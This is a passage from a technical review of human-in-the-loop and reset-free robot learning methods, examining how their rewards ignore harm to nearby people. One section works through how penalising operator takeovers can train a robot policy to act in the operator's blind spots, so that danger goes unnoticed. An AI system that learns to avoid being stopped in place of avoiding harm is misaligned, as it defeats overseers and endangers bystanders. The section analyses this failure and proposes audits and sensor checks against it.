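| Routing two cables | 0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

HIL-SERL may have needed more training time. ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, whereas most of the original HIL-SERL runs lasted longer. Developers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Still, HIL-SERL did worse than HG-DAgger on every task, so adding reinforcement learning to takeovers does not always work better than copying the takeovers.

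ReF-HIL makes more use of the human data. It learns a separate set of values from successful human experience and penalises the main value function for rating the actions recommended by that experience lower than those values do. It also ranks the robot's last few actions before a takeover below the recommended actions, which counters the tipped-cup problem. A "human action fence" marks the actions that resemble what people did in similar situations. The policy can seek higher value inside the fence without being penalised for departing from the human's exact action, but outside it the estimated value falls with distance from the recommended action. The fence helped on four tasks, but on the gear task success rose from 95% to 100% without it. The fence influences only learning and does not block an action the policy has already chosen, so it cannot replace a shield.

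The method also uses a particular kind of failure data. The operator can mark a situation as unrecoverable, and the learner then gives it the value of never succeeding:

value of an unrecoverable situation = −c × (1 + γ + γ² + …)

Here c is the penalty for each step, and the sum runs over the steps the value function looks ahead. This is reasonable for a dropped gear. But if an operator used the same mark for an injury, the policy would learn that hurting someone is exactly as bad as running out of time.

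In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) also compared HIL-SERL with their own method on two tasks, hanging up a packet of snacks with a real robot and placing a bowl in simulation. HIL-SERL scored 0% on both, with the operator in control at least 90% of the time, while BEE scored 85% on the first and 90% on the second. This is mainly evidence for starting from a capable model. BEE refines the output of a vision-language-action model that had already trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task, while HIL-SERL learned from scratch, with 90 episodes in total for the real task and 45 for the simulated one.

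BEE treats corrections as evidence of what matters to the operator. A separate model predicts how the person would correct each component of the proposed action and how much such corrections vary. The policy then has to keep the following average below a limit:

average over components of (policy's action − predicted correction)² ÷ variance of corrections

If the operator always keeps a cup upright but moves it along a different path each time, the policy has to copy the upright angle closely but is free to look for a better path. In tests on one arm, corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. BEE averaged 91.2% success over four tasks, compared with 38.8% for the model it started from. Retraining that model with DAgger lowered its success rate at plugging in a phone charger from 90% to 63.3%, so copying corrections can make a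 good policy worse.

### RECAP: learning from whole episodes

HIL-SERL trains a small network while the robot works, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6, instead collects a batch of episodes, retrains the model and repeats. Physical Intelligence released it in November 2025 and presented it at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, and later systems extended similar training to whole fleets. One round works like this:

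1. The model attempts the task many times. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when necessary.
2. A person labels each episode as a success or a failure, which determines its rewards.
3. The engineers train a value function on all the episodes collected for the task so far.
4. The value function scores each short sequence of the robot's actions, and the system marks the sequence as positive if it did sufficiently better than expected and as negative otherwise. It always marks the operator's corrections as positive.
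5. The engineers retrain the model on all the data, good and bad, with the mark added to its input as text. When the robot works, the input always contains the positive mark, so the model produces the kind of action that went with it.

The reward for each step t of an episode that ends at step T is

- 0 if t = T and the episode succeeded
- −C_fail if t = T and the episode failed
- −1 otherwise

A success after 300 steps therefore scores about −300. If C_fail is 500, a failure after 300 steps scores about −800. The score in step 4 is the advantage, which compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function V had predicted:

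advantage = rewards over N steps + V(N steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that the kitchen arm needs another 200 steps, so V is −200. If the arm grasps a plate cleanly and 50 steps later V is −140, the advantage is −50 − 140 + 200 = 10, because the arm is ten steps ahead of the prediction. If it fumbles the plate and V drops to −230 over the same 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 200 = −80. RECAP trains the model on both sequences but gives them opposite labels, so the model learns from failures without copying them.

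Marking every correction as positive is a shortcut. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour, and they rely on the robot's own attempts to refine the details.

In tests, two robot arms folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. Training on deployment data more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with fine-tuning the same model only on demonstrations. Success rates were about 90% or higher on everything except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without interruption.

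For box assembly, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers. Successes per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. Two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts raised the rate of folding T-shirts and shorts by 50%. In a separate test with a strict rule about how the collar must face, two rounds of 600 attempts without takeovers produced a policy with a 97% success rate. Performance fell when the researchers removed the autonomous attempts from the laundry training data, so the robot learned something from its own attempts that it did not learn from demonstrations and corrections.

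RECAP updates the policy in batches, so engineers could test each new version away from people before it returns to work, an advantage for bystanders that Amin and colleagues do not claim. HIL-SERL changes the policy while the robot is running, so the operator may face a new behaviour at any moment. RECAP's exploration is also milder, because it comes only from the model's own randomness and from operators' takeovers.

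### A reward with no term for people

RECAP's reward depends only on time and task success. If an arm running at 50 steps a second waits two seconds for a child to move a hand away, the episode scores 100 points less, but brushing the child's wrist does not by itself lower the score. The value function may even learn to mark the wait as negative.

The people who label the episodes could call any contact with a person a failure. But the penalty would have to be very large. Carrying on saves 100 points and risks C_fail with probability p, so the better score comes from waiting only if

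p × C_fail > 100

With C_fail = 500, waiting gives the policy a higher expected return only if the chance of contact is above 20%. To make it wait at a risk of one in a thousand, C_fail would have to exceed 100,000. Amin and colleagues' value function sorts returns into 201 bins. If those bins had to cover a range of 100,000 steps, each would span about 500 steps, or ten seconds, and a quick grasp would be hard to distinguish from a slow one. A separate value function for danger would probably work better than combining danger and task performance in one value, but it would need labelled examples of people in danger, which a record of successes and failures does not contain.

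The reported halving of failures is therefore weak evidence of fewer injuries. In box assembly, for instance, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time. Working faster could halve such failures while making the robot more dangerous to people nearby.

### Takeovers as a signal in their own right

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses takeovers as its only reward signal, whereas HIL-SERL and RECAP do not penalise them directly. It gives −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to all other steps. The value of an action is then minus the expected discounted number of takeovers after it, and the best policy is the one that people interrupt least.

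RLIF does not require good corrections. In one of the paper's examples, the safety driver of an autonomous car brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, while RLIF would learn to avoid the situations that made the driver brake. In simulated tests, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best version of DAgger, and the gap grew as the simulated expert got worse. RLIF does require people to take over more often when the robot is doing badly. Q-OIL, described earlier, takes the opposite approach and rewards the steps under human control.

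PVP4Real (2025) applies a related idea to mobile robots. At each step of a takeover, it raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the policy would have taken, then spreads these values to other steps. It trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot within about 15 minutes, with no task reward. The rejected actions provide useful failure data without the robot having to carry them out.

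The start of a humanoid takeover often produces poor data. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, an operator in a motion-capture suit controls the robot's body and hands. A supervisor pauses the policy, and the operator tries to match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate or pull the hands back while they adapt. This correction comes too late to protect anyone near the robot, so their safety depends on the pause.

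ROVE uses almost the same reward as RECAP, but it also applies the failure penalty at the end of this adaptation period. The robot's actions before the takeover then count as leading to a failure, while the recovery afterwards can still be rated highly. On a whiteboard-wiping task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%, with other settings equal. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied the whole takeover, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone. Each policy had only 20 test trials on the whiteboard and 30 on the toaster, so the exact figures are uncertain.

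ROVE also copes with clumsy recoveries by estimating values optimistically, counting outcomes better than the current estimate τ/(1 − τ) times as much as worse ones. Suppose half of the recoveries from some position score −100 and the other half −500. The average is −300, but with τ = 0.9 the estimate is −140. This optimism stops poor teleoperation from making a recoverable position look hopeless. But if the bad half were near misses with a person, the same calculation would hide most of the risk.

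GAINS chooses actions pessimistically. It learns the range of possible returns for each action, samples several actions from the policy and carries out the one whose poorer outcomes are least bad. Its reward is +10 for success and −1 for a takeover, which favors actions that are less likely to lead to a takeover. For a robot near people, pessimism seems the better default during exploration, provided the data includes bad outcomes.

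### Avoiding danger or avoiding being stopped

A penalty for takeovers teaches the policy to avoid whatever makes operators step in, which may not be the same as danger. Suppose the kitchen arm can pass in front of a guest, in full view of the camera (behaviour A), or reach around behind the guest, where the operator sees little (behaviour B):

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that become dangerous | 10% | 15% |
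| Share of these that the operator notices | 90% | 40% |
| Episodes with a takeover | 9% | 6% |
| Dangerous episodes that nobody stops | 1% | 9% |

With a reward of −1 for each takeover, A's average penalty is 0.09 per episode and B's is 0.06, so training favours B. Yet B is dangerous more often, and it produces nine times as many dangerous episodes that continue without a takeover. This can happen even if the policy has no concept of an operator and no tendency to deceive, because it tries both behaviours and B leads to fewer penalties.

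The penalty ranks the two wrongly whenever the relative difference in what operators notice is larger than the relative difference in danger. Here operators are 2.25 times as likely to notice A's dangers (90% against 40%), while B is only 1.5 times as dangerous. If operators noticed the same share of both, the penalty would favour A, as it should. The objection is therefore strongest where visibility varies a lot, for example around a person's body or at the edge of a camera's view.

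One reply is that real systems usually reward the task as well, and many unnoticed dangers also spoil the task. Take the GAINS rewards and assume that the operator rescues the task after every takeover. If a share q of the unnoticed dangerous episodes fails and loses the reward of 10, the expected costs are

- A: 0.09 + 0.01 × 10 × q
- B: 0.06 + 0.09 × 10 × q

A is the better choice when q exceeds 3.75%. This reply works well for spilled drinks and broken plates, but q is close to zero for an arm that hits someone's wrist and still delivers the plate.

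Engineers could also leave out the takeover penalty, as HIL-SERL and RECAP do. That weakens the incentive without removing it, because the policy still scores higher where nobody interrupts it. RECAP subtracts 1 point for every step, so if a takeover makes an episode 100 steps longer, A loses an average of 9 points per episode and B loses 6. Leaving out the penalty also discards information about the dangers that operators did notice.

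A better remedy is to penalise danger that the operator missed. Force sensors, distance logs and a shield's record of blocked actions can supply these penalties if they cover the operator's blind spots. People could also review recordings from extra cameras. Suppose reviewers check a random tenth of the episodes without a takeover, find 80% of the dangers in them, and give each a penalty of −10 to make up for the nine tenths they did not check. The expected penalty is then 0.09 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.098 for A and 0.06 + 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.132 for B, so training favours A. Unlike the operator, reviewers have time to replay a scene, but their penalties arrive only after the danger has passed.

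The robot experiments offer only indirect evidence on the objection. HIL-SERL's takeover rate fell to zero, and its policies then succeeded in separate trials without help, so they had learned more than how to keep the operator from intervening. But those trials measured only task success, not danger to people.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues penalised safety violations as well as takeovers. A violation meant leaving the workspace, moving too fast or colliding with the robot's own body. On a box-arranging task, the final GAINS policy committed no violations. Without its pessimistic choice of actions, there were on average 28 more violations during training, and success was 13.4% lower. Training can therefore reduce both takeovers and violations, but the simulator detected every violation, so the policy could not benefit from undetected ones. Zhang and colleagues left out the separate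 penalty on the real robots, reasoning that violations are not allowed there in practice.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing a blind spot when they had a robot insert a USB plug, a real-world task on which RLIF performed poorly. They think this was probably because people took over late or wrongly, as the task requires precision and the plug was hard to see. This suggests that a policy learns poorly from takeovers when the operator's view is blocked, but it does not show that the policy learns to make its mistakes where nobody can see them. To test for that, researchers could put a padded dummy with contact sensors in a known blind spot and check whether the arm hits it more often as takeovers become rarer.

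## Letting the robot practise without manual resets

Learning by trial and error takes hundreds of attempts, and somebody has to lay the table again after each one. If the kitchen arm needs 30 seconds for an attempt and a person needs another 30 to put the plates and cups back, 600 attempts take ten hours, and the person has to stay the whole time. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) argue that waiting for resets holds back many real robots, because data collection stops completely during the wait.

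Engineers can build machinery to reset a task, but a home has no room for such a rig for every task. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, describe a laboratory rig in which a funnel caught the balls that a robot hand dropped and a scripted second arm picked them up.

Letting the robot carry on without resets does not work well. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot that had to catch a ball in a cup. Once the ball was in the cup, the robot earned the full reward by keeping it there, so it never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup. Similarly, a robot arm that has cleared the table has nothing left to practise on.

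### A second policy that undoes the first

Leave No Trace, the method that Eysenbach and colleagues proposed, trains two policies together. The forward policy learns the task and the reset policy learns to restore the starting arrangement. For the kitchen arm, it would work like this:

1. The forward policy proposes a movement.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well the reset policy could restore the table after that movement.
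3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the arm does not make the movement and the reset policy takes control (an early abort). Otherwise the arm goes ahead.
4. When the attempt ends, the reset policy tries to put everything back.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the robot asks a person to reset the scene.

An ensemble of 20 networks produces the estimate in step 2, and by default the method uses the lowest of their 20 values. In the continuous-control tests, the reward per step was between 0 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so values could range from 0 to 100 (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100). The usual threshold was 10.

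Suppose the forward policy proposes pushing a glass 3 cm closer to the edge of the table. Nineteen of the twenty networks output values between 25 and 60, and the last outputs 7. Because 7 is below the threshold of 10, the arm does not push, and the reset policy moves the glass back. The average is above 10, so a rule based on the average would have allowed the push.

A threshold of 10 can still be quite permissive. If the reset reward is 1 when the glass is back in its place and 0 otherwise, and a successful reset takes 50 steps, then

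value = chance of success × 0.99⁵⁰ × 100 ≈ 60 × chance of success

The value reaches 10 when the chance of success is about 17%, so even with perfect estimates the arm could make a movement that leaves it only that chance of getting the glass back. Most of the tests used graded rewards, such as the distance from the starting position, so the threshold doesn't translate directly into a probability in those tests.

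On a simulated task of pushing a puck, Leave No Trace eventually reached the same reward as ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. On a simulated running robot beside a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and reached a higher reward, probably because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom. Allowing more reset attempts before each manual reset (a larger N) also reduced the number of manual resets, but a robot that is really stuck learns nothing during the extra attempts.

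Eysenbach and colleagues ran all these tests in simulation, where a program can check whether a reset has worked. They acknowledge two weaknesses that matter near people. The method treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts as no worse than pushing a block out of reach. The robot also can't learn to avoid a dangerous situation until it has been in that situation or a similar one and needed a person to get it out.

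An early abort relies on a learned estimate, whereas the shields described earlier calculate distances or energies. It also checks only the forward policy, so the reset policy moves the arm without this check, often just after something has nearly gone wrong.

### From one reset policy to a network of tasks

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that a policy which always starts from the same arrangement succeeds only from similar ones. Their system, R3L, replaces the reset policy with a perturbation controller, which earns rewards for reaching situations the robot has rarely seen. The controller and the task policy take turns, so each attempt at the task starts somewhere different.

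R3L trained a real three-fingered hand to turn a valve and to slide beads along a rod, using camera images and about 200 pictures of the finished task. The hand learned the two tasks unattended, in about 5 and 17 hours respectively. But its reward for novelty is worrying near people, because the robot could collect that reward by pushing a guest's hand on the table, which would produce images it has never seen before.

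Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, let several tasks reset one another. Their robot had a four-fingered hand on an arm and had to turn an object in its palm. When it dropped the object, a hand-written set of rules chose what to practise next:

- If the object was far from the centre of the table, the robot practised moving it back.
- If that had just failed, it practised a random disturbance instead.
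- Once the object was near the centre, it practised picking it up, then flipping its hand so that the object lay in the palm, then turning the object.

When the robot dropped an object, it could therefore practise the earlier steps. After 60 hours, it turned the object successfully about 70% of the time. In a second experiment, it learned in about 25 hours to insert a pipe into a fitting on the wall, succeeding more than 60% of the time. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier work had used a related idea to teach legged robots to walk.

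ARIEL, the method in *Don't Start From Scratch* (Walke, Yang and colleagues, 2022), cuts practice time for a skill below sixty hours by first training on data from other tasks, then adapting what it has learned into a forward skill and a backward skill for the new task. After 600 attempts, or about nine hours, a real arm's success rate at putting a toy tiger in a drawer rose from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10. The real robot still needed a manual reset every 20 to 30 attempts, because objects became stuck in places it could hardly reach.

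By 2024, forward and backward controllers were part of a standard software package, *SERL*. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) used them to teach an arm to move an object from one bin to another and back. With 20 demonstrations per task, training both policies took 105 minutes in total, and the learned policy succeeded in all 100 trials. Luo and colleagues still call reset-free learning an open problem and warn that this set-up may not suit every task.

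MoReFree, the method of Yang and colleagues, adds a world model so that the policy can do much of its practice on predicted movements. The robot still has to explore to collect data for the model. By default, it spends a fifth of its exploration rounds moving back and forth between starting and goal positions, and the rest going to unfamiliar places. MoReFree and a simpler method with a world model beat earlier reset-free methods on seven of eight simulated tasks.

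### Real robots in 2026

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured what this kind of practice requires on a cheap home-built arm. One policy moved a cube from a taped square into a tray, and another moved it back. Neither policy learned during the experiment, so the results cover the practice loop but not any improvement from it.

In 51 minutes of robot time over five sessions, the arm made 79 valid attempts, of which 58 succeeded. A person stepped in 11 times, including to set up the cube at the start of sessions. The robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to its home position and waiting for the success detector. The return to home was itself an unplanned reset. Without it, the first policy failed all five attempts in the loop, because every demonstration had started from the home position.

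Telrandhe and Sharma also tested a rule like the one in Leave No Trace, under which the robot called a person after two failures in a row. The robot asked for help twice as often per success as it did under a rule that limited calls to when the cube was out of reach, and the extra help saved no robot time. The experiment was too small to establish a difference between the rules. Attempts to put the cube in the tray succeeded 8 times out of 13 straight after a failure, compared with 28 out of 47 overall. Two failures in a row were therefore poor evidence that this robot's arm was stuck, which may explain why the extra calls saved no time.

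Other recent systems use large models to run the practice. According to *Practice Is Not Free*, FIND, the system in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), uses a vision-language model to choose tasks that a VLA has recently been failing at. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routine. For a robot that inserts a graphics card into a computer, the routine finds the card with a camera, checks the grip by measuring torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position along a path planned to avoid collisions. A written routine is easier to inspect than a learned reset policy, but its planner can avoid only what the cameras have detected.

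Robots that move around need different resets. A wheeled robot can drive to the next object, and *Find Something You Can't Do* reports that an earlier system, ReLMM, learned navigation and manipulation together without manual intervention. A humanoid that has fallen over may not be able to get up. The same paper describes Robot-Trains-Robot, in which a second robot acts as a teacher and provides resets, safety support and rewards. This helps protect the learner, but it puts a second moving machine in the room.

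### What "without human intervention" leaves out

Most of these experiments depended on a workspace that people had set up in advance so that little could go irreversibly wrong. Some of those people also came back during training.

| Experiment | Practice on a real robot | What kept the task recoverable | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (R3L) | About 5 and 17 hours | A valve that only turns, beads that stay on their rod | Took about 200 goal pictures per task |
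| Gupta and colleagues | About 60 and 25 hours | A bounded area, motion capture, hand-written rules for choosing tasks | Placed the objects and switched the robot on |
| Walke and colleagues (ARIEL) | About 9 hours for the longer runs | Objects the arm could usually still reach | Reset the scene every 20 to 30 attempts |
| Luo and colleagues (SERL) | 105 minutes | Bins of 20 × 30 cm | Gave 20 demonstrations per task |
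| Telrandhe and Sharma | 51 minutes, without learning | A tray and a taped square | Stepped in 11 times |

R3L's real tasks show how much the hardware can contribute to practice without manual resets. The researchers also had the hand reposition a loose object, but only in simulation and inside a box 30 cm wide. Gupta and colleagues used motion capture to track the object in the palm task, although they describe their training as free of special instrumentation. They also scripted the arm's position while the hand was learning to pick things up, and split the pipe insertion into two stages to reduce collisions.

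Simulations can provide the same help less visibly. In some of MoReFree's tests, artificial limits stopped the block from falling off the table. Yang and colleagues replaced these limits with walls in the harder versions. The block then tended to end up in corners and against the walls, and the policy learned to get it out. A kitchen table has no walls, so a robot practising on one could push a glass off the edge.

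The number of interventions is not enough to judge the labour either. With the two-failure rule, Telrandhe and Sharma's arm needed 10.4 seconds of human time per success, including 7.1 seconds for cubes knocked out of reach. A single repair took 130 seconds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations record human resets, fixed fallback behaviour and any interventions that stopped an action from reaching the robot. Otherwise, two systems with the same number of attempts can look equally autonomous when one needed far more help. Operators do some of the resetting even in large fleets.

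People return after long absences to reach into the workspace, instead of standing by throughout. For safety, these visits matter as much as the amount of labour. In one of Telrandhe and Sharma's sessions, two attempts began while somebody was still moving the cube by hand. The researchers excluded both as invalid because they lasted less than two seconds. They do not report any contact, and the arm was small, but a larger arm could injure someone if it started while they were reaching for a glass.

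### Asking for help with what cannot be undone

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train a classifier to recognise irreversible states. They define these as situations from which no sequence of the robot's actions leads back to the start, such as a mug lying on the floor. Their method, PAINT, uses the classifier in two ways:

- The value function gives any action that leads to an irreversible state a lower value than any action that keeps the robot out of one.
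- When the classifier puts the probability that the current state is reversible below 50%, the robot calls a person.

The person resets the scene and labels the recording. They don't have to look at every moment, because once the mug is on the floor it stays there. If a moment halfway through is still reversible, so is everything before it, and the person needs to search only the second half. By repeatedly halving the search, they can find the first irreversible moment in a recording of 25,000 steps with about 15 labels.

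On simulated manipulation tasks, PAINT needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. At ten actions a second, that would average one intervention every 50 minutes over 83 hours of practice. PAINT also needed about 1,000 to 2,000 labels. Xie and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work, and they warn that the robot may call for help very late in training if that is when it first reaches an irreversible state.

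In PAINT, the robot calls for help after it classifies its state as stuck, which is later than an early abort. The call brings someone to repair the damage that the penalty is meant to prevent. This is adequate when a mug has fallen on the floor, but too late when a hand is caught under a plate.

After calling for help, the robot can make random movements while it waits, to collect more varied examples of being stuck. In a simulated maze, PAINT learned less efficiently without these movements. In a kitchen they would be a problem, because the arm would still be moving when somebody walked up to help.

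### Is a reversible action a safe one?

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that reversible sequences of actions are safe because the robot can always undo them. This is a reasonable rule for objects, since a plate that the arm can put back is probably unbroken. In their simulations, a stricter threshold for reversibility also kept the robots out of unsafe states more often.

The ensemble might offer people some protection. If a guest sits down at a table where the arm has always practised alone, the 20 networks may give different values for the unfamiliar scene, and one low value is enough to stop the forward policy. However, the reset policy, which was also trained without guests, then takes over and keeps the arm moving. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that, on their continuous tasks, it made little difference whether they used the lowest, average or highest value to decide when to switch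 policies.

The larger problem is that the reset value, like the task rewards discussed earlier, has no term for people. If the arm hits a guest's wrist while carrying a cup, it can still bring the cup back. The reset value might therefore be 60 both before and after the blow, and the forward policy gets approval for the movement.

A reward based only on pictures of a successful reset could even rise when the robot frightens someone. If the pictures show an empty table, a person leaning over it makes the scene match them less well, and an arm that startles the person into leaving improves the match. No one has reported this in an experiment, but nothing in such a reward would prevent it.

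PAINT's labelling method has a related gap because it assumes that every state before a reversible one was also reversible. If the arm traps somebody's fingers for a second, releases them and then puts the plate back, the recording ends in a reversible state. A labeller would mark the whole recording as reversible without looking at the moment the fingers were trapped. The shortcut is correct for mugs and plates, but harm to people needs a separate label.

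Requiring reversibility also rules out much useful work. A robot arm can't undo pouring tea or slicing bread, although neither action hurts anyone. Leave No Trace assumes that at least one successful outcome can be undone, so it can't be used for many kitchen tasks unless someone brings fresh ingredients.

Practice also increases the time people could spend near a moving arm. If clearing the table takes five minutes a day, 60 hours of practice involves about as much movement as two years of ordinary use. In a forward-and-backward scheme, half of the movement may be resetting, which the user never asked for and may not expect.

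When a robot practises without an operator, its contact with people may go unrecorded. An operator who sees the arm brush someone's sleeve can take over, and the takeover leaves a record, though the operator may not notice every near miss. Gupta and colleagues based their rewards on the positions and angles of the object and the robot. If that robot had brushed someone's sleeve in the fortieth hour, its training data could have contained only another successful attempt at moving the object to the centre. Automatic recovery models such as UniIntervene raise the same concern because they replace some of the checks a person would have made.

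### What practice near people would need

Speed and force limits would have to cover every arm movement, including resets, random disturbances and the return to the home position. A shield that checks only the task policy would leave perhaps half the practice unprotected.

When the robot calls for help, its arm should also stop, and stay stopped until the person has moved out of its reach and pressed a button to restart it. That would have prevented Telrandhe and Sharma's two invalid attempts. It would also rule out PAINT's random movements after a call, though the robot would learn somewhat less well. A humanoid must stay balanced or supported when it stops, or it could fall on the person who comes to help.

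The robot would then need a way to register harm to people. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving different manual resets different costs, and Telrandhe and Sharma propose a scheduler that does something similar:

score = learning gain − (weight₁ × time + weight₂ × joint travel + weight₃ × interventions)

While the policies are not learning, success replaces learning gain in the measure. An injury that needs no reset does not add to any of the three penalties. A designer could also log the closest distance to a person and the highest contact force, but in a weighted sum, a large enough learning gain could still offset a collision. It would be better to end practice when a fixed limit is crossed, with the logged distances and forces providing the missing evidence. These measurements require sensors that detect people, which a camera trained only to find a cube cannot do.

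The simplest way to protect people is to have the robot practise when nobody is there. Manual resets required someone in the room. With automatic resets, a lab can lock the door, let the arm work overnight and stop it if the door opens. This probably improves safety more than reversibility does. Some of the practice can also happen in simulation. In *RESET* (2026), a robot program improves itself in a simulated world rebuilt from one real demonstration, and real robots run only the final version. Four kinds of robot ran such programs, including a Unitree G1 humanoid on four tasks.

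However, the policy learns nothing about guests by practising in an empty kitchen or in a simulation without people. The speed and force limits therefore have to stay on when people come back, no matter how many successful attempts the arm made while they were away.

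## Learning from many robots with few operators

The 60 hours of practice that Gupta and colleagues' robot hand needed would take 96 robots about 38 minutes, if each could use what the others learned. In a fleet, every robot runs the same policy in its own workplace. For kitchen arms in many homes, training would run as follows:

1. Each arm clears its own table. An operator takes over when necessary, and someone labels the attempt a success or a failure.
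2. When the attempt ends, the arm uploads the recording to a central computer.
3. A learning program trains the shared policy on everyone's recordings.
4. The program sends the new policy to all the arms, which load it before their next attempt.

This loop can be fast. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 41 seconds from the end of an episode until the learner could use it, and 38 seconds from the release of a new policy until a robot had loaded it. A correction in one kitchen could therefore, within minutes, change how a robot arm moves in another.

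### Which robot gets the operator

Monitors such as those in Sirius-Fleet and ARMADA can call for help, but if several robots call at once, something has to decide who goes first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, made this a formal problem with N robots and a much smaller number M of operators, each of whom can help one robot at a time. At every time step, the system gives each robot a priority score and applies these rules:

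- An operator who has started helping a robot stays for a minimum time, and longer if the robot still ranks high.
- A free operator goes to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping.
- A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is free.

Hoque and colleagues judge such rules by the return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

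Hoque and colleagues divide the average reward per robot by one plus the human time, counted in hundreds of time steps. Suppose three robots with one operator complete 30 tasks, each worth a reward of 1, and the operator helps for 900 steps. The return is ⅓ × 30 ÷ (1 + 9) = 1. If the operator spends another 500 steps controlling an arm because a child is beside it, and no extra task gets done, the return falls to ⅓ × 30 ÷ (1 + 14) = 0.67. The measure counts the time spent protecting the child as wasted effort. Hoque and colleagues mention minimising safety violations as an alternative objective, but they did not choose it.

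Their own priority rule puts robots that can no longer continue first, such as those that have fallen over. Next come robots whose policy is uncertain, measured by the disagreement within an ensemble, and then robots that are likely to become unable to continue, according to a learned estimate. Early in training, the rule leaves out stuck robots, because operators produce more useful data at that stage by controlling working ones.

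In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this rule achieved up to 8.8 times the baselines' return on human effort. But the supervisors were trained programs, and the formulation assumes that they always know what is going on and can switch robots instantly. In a physical trial, where two people supervised four arms pushing a cube around a small workspace, the rule again did best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a poorer signal with human teachers because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the networks disagree even where no robot needs help.

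### Three robots and one free operator

Suppose one operator is free when robot arms in three kitchens need attention. Arm A has gotten a plate stuck, and nobody is in the kitchen. Arm B has paused over an unfamiliar bowl while an adult stands across the room. Arm C is quickly clearing a table while a child reaches across it.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing alone | 5% | 50% | 90% |
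| Chance of finishing with help | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Gain from helping | 90 points | 45 points | 5 points |
| Chance of injuring someone in the next minute | 0% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Rank by task progress | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank by danger to people | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. A designer could combine them by adding the danger, multiplied by a weight w, to the gain. Arm C then comes before arm A if

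0.05 + 0.02w > 0.90

which means w must be above 42.5. In other words, C comes first if an injury counts as at least 43 failed tasks, which it surely should.

The Fleet-DAgger rule would probably send the operator to A, which is stuck, and then to B, which is uncertain. C would come last unless the child made the scene look unfamiliar. A designer could define a person within reach as a safety violation, but early in training the rule gives violations no priority. The risk estimate also starts from a dataset of past violations, which would have to include dangerous encounters with people.

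Even with the right ranking, an operator might be too slow to protect the child, so arm C should stop automatically instead of waiting in a queue. Once it has stopped, the operator should check that nobody is trapped before ranking the robots by how much human help would improve the task.

Remote operators also need a working connection. *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing which robots to help when the network is unreliable. It favours corrections that are informative and different from one another. In simulations with 100 robots, including one with conditions from a real 5G network, the method raised the return on human effort by up to 3.37 times. The gains were greatest where connections were unstable, according to the UT Austin Swarm Lab (2024).

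Favouring varied corrections makes sense for learning, since ten arms making the same mistake may need only one correction. But if the mistake is reaching towards people, all ten households need protection. Helping an arm with a poor connection is a bad use of an operator's time, yet that is also the arm the operator is least able to stop, so it needs a local rule that stops it when the connection fails.

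### SOP: sending corrections to the whole fleet

Three systems published in 2026 applied the fleet loop to large vision-language-action models on real robots. All three come from teams that include the robot maker AgiBot, so their results are not independent of one another.

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran HG-DAgger and RECAP continuously on a fleet of ten two-armed robots. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, all with one shared policy. The learner gives each task an equal share of the training data. Within a task, it mixes old demonstrations with the fleet's recent recordings, and draws more from the recordings when the policy fits them badly. It keeps the recordings' share between 20% and 80% so that the demonstrations always remain part of training.

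After three hours, the version with HG-DAgger succeeded in 94% of grocery trials, 96% of laundry trials and 98% of box trials. It did better than the version with RECAP, most clearly on groceries. In a separate test with a weaker starting model, data about the policy's own mistakes raised success much more than further demonstrations did. Three hours of training with SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%, while 80 more hours of demonstrations raised it only from 57.6% to 61.2%.

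Pan and colleagues describe the gains from adding robots as near-linear, but they tested this with at most four robots, on the grocery task:

| Robots | Minutes to reach 80% success | Total robot-hours | Success after 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
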